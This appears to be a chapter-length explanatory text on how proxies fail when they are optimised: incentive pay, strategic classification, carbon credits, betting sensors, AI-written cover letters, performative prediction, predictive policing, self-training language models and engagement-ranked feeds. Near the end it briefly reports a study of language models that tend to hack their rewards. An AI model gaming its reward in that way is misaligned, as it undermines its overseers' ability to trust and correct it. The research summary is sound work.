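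The firm could instead use a cruder measure, a + b, which counts both kinds of effort equally even though repairs are worth more. The best rate is then 3.5 and the surplus is 12.25, almost as good as paying for the goal itself. If noise in this measure adds a risk cost equal to the square of the pay rate, the best rate drops to 1.75 and the surplus to about 6.1, which is still more than a perfectly precise count of tickets would yield. With three times as much risk, the surplus would be about 3.1, less than with the ticket count.

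The firm can't learn these effects from last year's figures, because employees then had no reason to favour one kind of effort over another. It needs to know what happens when someone deliberately raises the measure.

### Gaming and real improvement

The employee who neglects repairs still does useful work, but other responses only raise the number. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils to improve her own performance rating.

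Computer scientists have studied such responses as strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as applicants to admit and applicants to reject. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that notices pupils do better when their parents own many books. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy many books without reading them.

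Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. The school publishes its rule first. Each family then changes its features if admission is worth more than the change costs. The school wants its decisions to match what each family was like before any changes, so it should account for the families' responses when choosing the rule.

Suppose the school wants to admit children whose homes originally held more than 100 books, and each family will buy up to 99 books to get a place. If the school requires 101 books, families that started with only two can qualify. If it requires 200, only families that started with at least 101 can qualify. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but every family that started with between 101 and 199 books has to buy useless ones.

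This requires the school to know roughly what gaming costs. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost, including the price of books, and proved that the general problem is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it classified reviews more accurately than a standard method even when there was little gaming and the estimated costs were somewhat wrong. They don't consider secrecy a reliable alternative, because outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

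In the game, changing a person's features never changes the quality those features are used to predict. That is reasonable for unread books but not for everything people do to meet a standard. Someone who studies for an exam may also learn the subject. If a school treats every higher score as manipulation, it will keep raising the score it requires, even when people have improved.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement in causal terms. Gaming changes a rule's prediction of the quality the decision-maker cares about without changing the quality itself, while improvement changes the quality too. By their definition, a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average quality above what it would have been without the rule, and encourages gaming otherwise.

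In one example, a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and often help to write). Applicants learn this and contribute more. The rule improves the applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if good engineers merely tend to contribute. Past data may show the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases, so the company can't tell from the correlation which is true.

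Miller and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable, because anyone who had a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to discover which variables cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as causal discovery. It is still possible, since people often have causal knowledge from experiments or experience, but more data of the same kind won't necessarily help.

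A measure that is only a symptom of quality can still encourage real improvement. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but a well-guarded exam can make people study because studying is easier than cheating. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule based only on a symptom encourages improvement because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than changing the symptom alone. Whether a measure encourages gaming therefore depends partly on how hard it is to fake. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) builds on the distinction between causes and symptoms with a learning method that accounts for both the changes people make to their features and the real changes in outcome that follow.

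Three markets, in carbon credits, bets on the weather and freelance work, show how these problems arise when the number decides who gets paid.

### Carbon credits for a waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an unwanted by-product and a very strong greenhouse gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Companies in richer countries could buy these credits and use them to meet their emissions limits.

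Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, found that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits for burning the gas as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits would cost buyers more than €4.5 billion, whereas paying directly for the equipment to burn the gas and for its operation would cost about €100 million.

Suppose a factory produces 20 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant, and a credit sells for €10. Destroying the gas earns 234 credits, or €2,340. If the factory runs its process less carefully and produces 30 kilograms, it earns €3,510. It can also make more refrigerant than it can sell profitably, because the credits cover the loss. In both cases, the extra gas exists only because the factory is paid to destroy it, so destroying it does not benefit the climate. Each credit still allows the buyer to emit another tonne of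 carbon dioxide.

The failure was a measurement gap. The treaty aimed to cut emissions below what they would have been without the project, and no meter can record that level, though the equipment may have measured the destroyed gas accurately. The rules used an estimate, called a baseline, which the factories could influence through their own production. In Miller and colleagues' terms, destroying gas that a factory would otherwise have released is improvement, while making gas in order to destroy it is gaming.

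The mechanism's first repair was to restrict HFC-23 credits to established factories and limit how much gas could earn them, using past production as a guide. Evidence from Russia suggests that such limits matter. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, studied projects under a related Kyoto scheme that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. All the projects raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by producing more. Given the timing, ordinary changes in demand are an unlikely explanation for all of these increases.

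The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. This removed the reward for making extra waste gas to sell credits there, but it also removed a reason to destroy the gas that factories would produce anyway. Funding destruction directly or requiring it by law avoids the problem because neither pays a factory more for producing more gas.

### A thermometer that settled bets

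In April 2026, readings from a temperature sensor at a Paris airport settled bets on Polymarket, an online prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of events. The readings led to allegations of tampering and a police inquiry. The allegations alone don't establish that anyone tampered with the sensor, and a bettor can win on an unlikely temperature without doing so.

The weakness exists whether or not anyone exploited it in this case. A bettor who can warm one sensor can change the outcome of the bet without changing the weather. In the game Hardt and colleagues describe, people manipulate a feature when the reward exceeds the cost. Here the reward grows with the size of the bet, while the cost of warming a thermometer stays the same. A sensor that is safe from tampering when only pilots and forecasters use it can become a target once enough money depends on it. Tampering would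 also give the pilots and forecasters false data.

If the contract pays based on the air temperature, a tampered sensor creates a measurement gap. If it pays based on whatever the sensor records, the measurement is correct by definition, and the gap is in the specification, since most bettors presumably want to bet on the weather.

A second sensor is an obvious fix, but how well it works depends on where it is and how disagreements between the readings are settled. If the two sensors are side by side, warming both may be almost as easy as warming one. Placing them several kilometres apart makes them harder to reach, but their readings may then differ by a degree even without tampering, which can be enough to decide a bet. Using the median reading from three widely spaced stations would protect against one faulty or altered sensor, though not against someone who could reach two. Limiting the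 size of bets would also help by reducing the reward for tampering.

France's national gambling regulator has since ordered internet providers to block access to Polymarket, as Mamudi (2026) reported on 20 July in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*. The order doesn't establish that anyone tampered with the temperature sensor. A block can reduce betting from France, but it doesn't protect the sensor from bettors elsewhere.

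### Cover letters written by software

A measure can lose its value without anyone breaking a rule. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers reply with a price and a brief cover letter. Tailoring a letter to the job used to take some effort, so employers could learn something about the worker from it. On 19 April 2023, the platform gave workers on certain paid plans a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

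Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications from three months before the launch to five months after it. They measured tailoring by how much a letter shared the job post's distinctive words. Before the launch, applicants whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored had a higher chance of winning the job, by 17% of the average chance.

Using the tool raised the tailoring of letters by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the letters written with the tool within a minute of the click.

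After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers fell to about zero. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Workers who still wrote their own letters therefore got less credit for tailoring them, because employers couldn't reliably tell which letters were written with the tool.

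These figures describe what employers responded to. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined both this and whether tailored letters still identified good workers, using coding jobs on the same platform. A language model scored each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it engaged with the job. Before language models spread, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the worker, once hired, would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the relationship was indistinguishable from zero. Employers gave the letters less weight but did not disregard them. A letter one standard deviation better had helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by about $26, and this fell to about $15.

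The reason seems to be that the score no longer reflected effort. Before, workers who spent longer on an application generally wrote more tailored letters. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores also rose sharply, with these letters averaging 11.9, against 5.2 for all letters in the earlier period.

The evidence has limits. Galdin and Silbert could observe job outcomes only for people whom employers had hired. Cui and colleagues compared workers with and without the tool to study tailoring, but their estimates of how much employers valued tailoring rely mostly on comparing the market before and after the tool's release. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so some of the change may be due to other software. Still, the two studies measured tailoring differently and found the same decline. The decline was also larger among employers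 who had recently hired on the platform, about 51% against 29% for the others, as one would expect if they understood what the letters had once been worth.

Employers wanted capable, interested workers but couldn't observe these qualities, so they had used tailored applications as a proxy. They then began relying more on evidence that is harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger, but they found no significant change at the offer stage.

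The repair appears to have worked in the short run, at least for the market as a whole. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. But these totals could stay the same while different people got the work. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. In their simulation of a market where letters carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total economic value falls by only 1%, so most of the harm is to good workers who lose jobs to cheaper ones. These are predictions from a model, and letters in the real market still carried some information.

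Relying on reputation also favours people who already have one. A capable newcomer could once make up for having no reviews by writing a careful letter, but now has fewer ways to stand out. Cui and colleagues expect the loss of this option to be more serious for first-time job seekers and university applicants, who may have no comparable record to offer instead.

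## Predictions that change what they predict

Employers on Freelancer.com lost a useful measure because applicants changed what they sent. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher payments then make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

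The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling. Other predictions are self-negating, as when a navigation service reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what it forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, illustrate the reply with a line drawn inside a square, showing the outcome that each possible forecast would cause. If the outcome responds without sudden jumps, the line has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. This proves that a self-confirming forecast exists, but it doesn't prove that the forecast is desirable.

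### Where retraining leads

Machine learning usually assumes that a model can't affect the source of its data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would arise if a model with parameters θ were in use. Strategic classification is a special case in which the map describes how people respond to the published rule.

Developers commonly deal with shifting data by retraining. They fit the best model to the data gathered under the last one, put it into use, and repeat. "Best" here means the lowest average loss, where loss is a number for how wrong a prediction was. Two kinds of model matter in this process:

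- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself. Retraining returns the same model, so the process stops.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would bring about.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a developer can easily check stability by collecting current data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it does any better than the deployed one. Developers can't check optimality this way, because current data don't show what would happen under a model that nobody has used.

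Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and its slope can change by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

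If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. A navigation service that predicts a jam may send drivers elsewhere and empty the road. After retraining on the new data, it may predict a clear road and send them back. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed these details slightly, but diverged when they changed them a lot.

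### A lender that doubles its defaults

Suppose a lender predicts the same default risk, t, for every member of a group of similar borrowers, and charges a higher interest rate when t is higher. Suppose also that the true default rate is 0.10 + 0.5t. Then one borrower in ten defaults at the lowest interest rate, where t = 0, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a percentage point of real risk.

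The lender starts with a prediction of t = 0 and observes a default rate of 0.10. It retrains, predicts 0.10 and raises its charges, and the default rate rises to 0.15. The next rounds give 0.175 and 0.1875, and the rate approaches 0.20. Retraining would not change a prediction of 0.20, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

The theorem predicts this convergence. For squared loss (the squared difference between prediction and outcome), γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. Here ε is 0.5, and the distance to 0.20 halves each round. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of real risk, the predictions would climb faster and faster until everyone defaulted.

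At 0.20 the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted rate matches the rate that occurs, but defaults have doubled. Count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. A fifth of borrowers then have a loss of 0.8² = 0.64 and the rest have a loss of 0.2² = 0.04, for an average of 0.16. If the lender always predicted zero, one borrower in ten would default and the average loss would be only 0.10. The average loss for a prediction t is 0.10 + 0.3t, so zero is the performatively optimal prediction.

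The lender can't see this in its own records:

| Prediction | Loss on data gathered at the stable point | Loss once in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An analyst who tested the zero prediction on existing data would reject it, because 20% of those borrowers did default. To discover the mistake, the lender would have to charge some borrowers a different rate and see how many defaulted.

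Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close when predictions have little effect on outcomes. Their bound on the distance is 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For this lender the bound is 0.5, half the range of possible predictions, so it gives little assurance that the two models are close.

### Accuracy and the goal

Judging each model on the data it brings about is an improvement, but it still measures only accuracy. In a riskier group, the default rate is 0.50 + 0.5t when the lender predicts t. If the lender predicts zero, half the borrowers default and the average loss is 0.50. If it predicts 1, every borrower defaults and the loss is zero, so the optimal prediction produces the worst outcome for borrowers. In the safer group, the optimal prediction was also good for borrowers, but only because defaults get easier to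 predict as they become rarer.

This is a specification gap because the written objective is accurate prediction, while the lender presumably wants repaid loans or profit, and the borrowers want loans they can afford. A rate that doubles defaults could even be the more profitable one. Accuracy measured inside the loop can't show whether a rate serves any of these goals, because the lender checks its predictions against outcomes the loop produced.

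Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise predictions can always find calibrated ones efficiently, even when outcomes respond abruptly to them. The 1954 result required a smooth response and gave no practical method. But Perdomo also constructed a case in which a model's predictions pass every calibration test yet explain none of the variation in outcomes, and the model has the highest performative risk (average loss on the data a model brings about) of all the available models.

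In medicine, a prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts or help prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the estimate. Another model predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If a warning leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient well, the prediction turns out wrong even though it was useful. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a potentially "paradoxical notion" when predictions affect outcomes.

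*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cautions against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law. The lender example shows one difference, since its predictions and outcomes move closer together with each round instead of diverging, and this agreement hides the damage.

### Patrols that collect their own evidence

The lender sees what happens to every borrower, but many systems also determine which outcomes anyone observes. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it trains its next model only on approved loans, as Fybish and Susnjak note.

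The best-known studies of this problem concern predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug use actually occurred by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics.

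Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to places already over-represented in the records. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

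So far the patrols had no effect on the records, so Lum and Isaac then simulated a feedback loop for each day of 2011. They added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and used the enlarged record for its next predictions. The predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the effect with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one neighbourhood and black balls for those in another. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour. In this model the officer finds crime at the true rate, so the choice of where to look is the only source of prejudice or error in the records.

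Suppose two neighbourhoods have crime rates of 10% and 11%. If the urn starts out evenly split, the 11% neighbourhood gains 11 balls for every 10 the other gains. Once it has 60% of the balls, it also gets 60% of the visits, and so about 62% of the new balls. Its share keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues proved that this neighbourhood ends up with all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on the initial records, and more patrols never correct it.

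They also ran the urn model with Oakland figures. Two neighbourhoods had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, so a proportional split would give the first 56.7% of patrols. The model gave it 100%. The error is smaller when the records include crimes reported by residents, because those can be recorded without a patrol. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the paper's formula gives the first neighbourhood about 60% of patrols.

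The proposed correction discards some of the records. If patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods 90% of the time, the department drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. This keeps the first neighbourhood from counting for more merely because officers were there more often. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. The correction only filters the input, so it needs no access to the software's internal workings. In a year-long simulation of PredPol, repeated 300 times, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the true ratio.

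But the correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one neighbourhood, the records will still be skewed after filtering, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may then fail. Nor can it recover information about a place officers never visit.

### Objections and later evidence

Critics of the Oakland study objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and did not predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, Lum answered that the Oakland data were crime reports and included incidents without an arrest. The researchers chose drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison. Lum also addressed the objection that people don't always use drugs where they live, replying that the feedback simulation would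 work the same way even if the map of drug use were wrong. That is true, but the simulation's crucial step, that patrols discover 20% more crime, is also an assumption. Patrols might instead deter crime, which would make the feedback stabilising.

A randomised field trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty small areas to patrol, and a random draw determined whether it was an algorithm's or a human analyst's. The algorithm used data on burglaries and car crime, which police mostly learn about from victims' reports. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested between algorithm days and analyst days. The mapped areas had about twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but they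 also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third.

This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions and presumably added to the same crime records, so any bias that built up in those records over months would have affected both. The trial also did not test whether the analysts' maps or the arrests themselves were biased, and it had no data on stops and searches. Brantingham had a stake in the result, since PredPol was based on his team's research, according to an American Mathematical Society column. Even so, he and his co-authors wrote that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue, the case Lum and Isaac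 simulated.

The Markup (2021) reported that there had been few independent empirical reviews of predictive policing software because vendors had not released their raw data. It also noted that the Oakland study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol called the criticisms off-base and said its algorithm used no data on race. But the urn result does not depend on race data, because the urn contains only counts of crimes by place. The runaway effect is well established mathematically, but how strongly it operated in real police departments remains unclear.

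### Language models that learn from their own output

A similar loop can arise when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. If a model serves one group of users badly, those users may leave, and the next round of data will contain fewer of their requests. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this at small scale in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, using models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They had no data from real users, so they set each group's share of the data themselves.

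In one task, models continued news articles, and each generation trained on continuations written by the one before. Over three generations, the researchers cut the share of left-leaning articles among the prompts from 40% to 22%. A classifier judged whether each continuation leaned left or right, on a test set split evenly between the two. For Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share rose from 56% to 71%. The share reached only 60% when the model trained on real articles with the same decline in left-leaning articles. It reached 65% when each generation restarted from the original base model instead of continuing from the latest version.

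Preference bias, the tendency to favour one group's kind of content, therefore grew. Another kind of bias shrank. In a mathematics task, the accuracy gap between easy school problems and hard olympiad problems narrowed, but overall accuracy also fell. Someone tracking only the gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness while the models were getting worse at mathematics.

The changing mix of users may have mattered less than training on the models' own output. In a comparison with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 74% when the left-leaning group shrank, and to 75% when fresh prompts kept the mix constant. The rise also depends on the training method. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen only for writing quality, and the share fell slightly, from 63% to 61%.

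Wang, Cai and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by filtering the training data. The model wrote at least four answers to each prompt, and a formula scored them for fluency and for similarity to the article's real continuation, a proxy for preserving its political leaning. The filter kept the highest-scoring answers and included extra ones from the disadvantaged group. On the news task, this reduced bias more than the four alternatives did. On another task, which measured a preference for factual over creative writing, it came second to keeping all the earlier data, including the original human text.

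The filter is itself a proxy, and the researchers warn that badly designed rules could introduce new bias. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a common kind of filter, in which a separate reward model picks the answers to train on. The filter's effect on misalignment depended on which flaw the model started with. Among models that tended to hack their rewards, filtering reduced misalignment in 13 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance. The paper recommends auditing such filters for their effect on alignment instead of assuming that they only improve quality.

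### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can also destroy information, an effect researchers call model collapse. Suppose 1% of customers' questions concern a rare fault, and a model trains on 100 questions drawn from that mix. The chance that none of them mentions the fault is 37%. If that happens and the next model is trained only on this one's output, the fault is permanently lost. Over many generations, this process removes rare cases and leaves the common ones.

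In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) report an early experiment with language models trained on their own output. They used logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. The models went on producing correct expressions, but the expressions became less varied, which a test of correctness alone would have missed. Adding fresh data slowed the decline without stopping it.

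Researchers disagree about how likely collapse is outside the laboratory, partly because they define it differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites an earlier paper that found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare data or the appearance of invented data. *Position* (2025), a critique of this literature, objects that some prominent studies assume developers delete all existing data after each generation and train only on the newest output. It considers a scenario in which synthetic text accumulates on the internet alongside human text more realistic. In the mathematical results it cites, error grows without limit if new data replace the old, but stays bounded if data accumulate. When developers train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, error seems to level off, though nobody had proved that it must.

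Accumulation does not always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero, provided the amount of data grows slowly with the number of generations. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, as the paper shows with artificial examples.

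Keeping old data helps prevent model collapse because the original human text is still a correct record of what people wrote. But if the lender trained on all its past loans instead of only the latest round, its predicted default rate would rise more slowly and still approach 0.20, because each new group of borrowers would really default more often.

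## Engagement as a stand-in for what users want

A social media feed runs on a feedback loop much like the lender's. Software predicts how each user will respond to a post, uses those predictions to choose what to show, then learns from how the user responds. Platforms call these responses (likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent watching) engagement, and commonly treat them as evidence of what people want to see.

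### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter, now X, published its ranking formula in 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* For each post that might appear in a user's feed, models estimate the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top. The models learn to estimate the probabilities from users' past behaviour, and the company sets the weights.

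*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X released a newer version of its code, including the working weights, on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with AI help, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004.

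Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a glacier and a 1% chance of replying to it. If only those two actions count, the photo scores 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15. The user has a 4% chance of liking an infuriating political post but an 8% chance of replying to it, so that post scores 0.42 and ranks higher. A 0.1% chance that the user reports the post would cut its score to about 0.19, still above the photo's, and a 0.2% chance would push it below zero.

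People reply to and report posts much less often than they like them, so these actions need large weights to affect the ranking at all. The weights therefore don't mean that X considers one reply as good as ten likes. A large weight also makes the feed more sensitive to whatever leads people to take that action, including anger.

If the user replies to the political post, the ranking system uses that reply in its next predictions and scores similar posts higher. The glacier photo may have been too far down for the user to see, so the system has no data on whether they would have enjoyed it. Similarly, a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid their loans.

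### The case for trusting engagement

The argument for ranking by engagement is that users can ignore any post and close the app whenever they like, so what they do shows what they want. Economists often infer people's preferences from their free choices in this way, an approach known as revealed preference. If somebody watches one video to the end and skips another, the first was probably worth more to them. By the same reasoning, somebody who stays for an hour gets more from the visit than somebody who leaves after five minutes, so a feed that raises engagement serves its users better.

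Platforms also have little other evidence of what users want, because they seldom observe stated preferences, which people express in surveys or through buttons such as "not interested". Users also respond to engagement ranking. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform when it ranked their feed by engagement than when it showed the newest posts first.

The weakest step is inferring what people want from what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

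### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues turned this into a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The user sees one item after another:

- While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v on average. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per item.
- After each item, the considered self remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
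- Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item without deciding whether to leave.

The average visit then lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items. The first term is the time the considered self wanted to spend, and the second is the extra time the user then takes to leave. The average net value of a visit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). If this is negative, the considered self doesn't open the app.

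Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of eight items, but one is worth four times as much to the user as the other. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement will rise steadily until users abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest visits always gives the user zero net value.

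Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content can also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p as v = 2 + 0.8p, the net value climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and visits last nearly 14 items. The example of the employee who divides ten hours between tickets and repairs shows the same rise and fall.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so it fails only because engagement is an imperfect measure of their happiness. A real platform that sells advertising may aim for long visits whether or not they make users happy, in which case users' complaints would be about the goal rather than the measure.

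The model shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also leaves part of the revealed-preference argument intact, because in the model the considered self opens the app only when the visit is worthwhile overall. Whether people come back may therefore be a better signal than how long they stay, and some researchers have built recommenders on that idea. However, people can also open an app out of habit.

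### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, directly compared engagement with stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

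The differences below are in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting more such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
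| Wanting more such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, so engagement had some value as a measure. It failed on politics, where the ranking favoured tweets that users were less likely to want. Those tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

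One possible remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

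Stated preference is therefore also a proxy, and a feed that follows it could leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones largely avoided this problem. The simulation was limited to a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Readers might welcome civil posts from their opponents if the pool included more such posts.

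### Replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the behaviour behind this kind of mismatch. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and tradition, and measured the values expressed in posts in the users' feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed generally matched their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

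Replies seem to explain the conflict, because people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, while they mostly liked and reposted ones they agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes.

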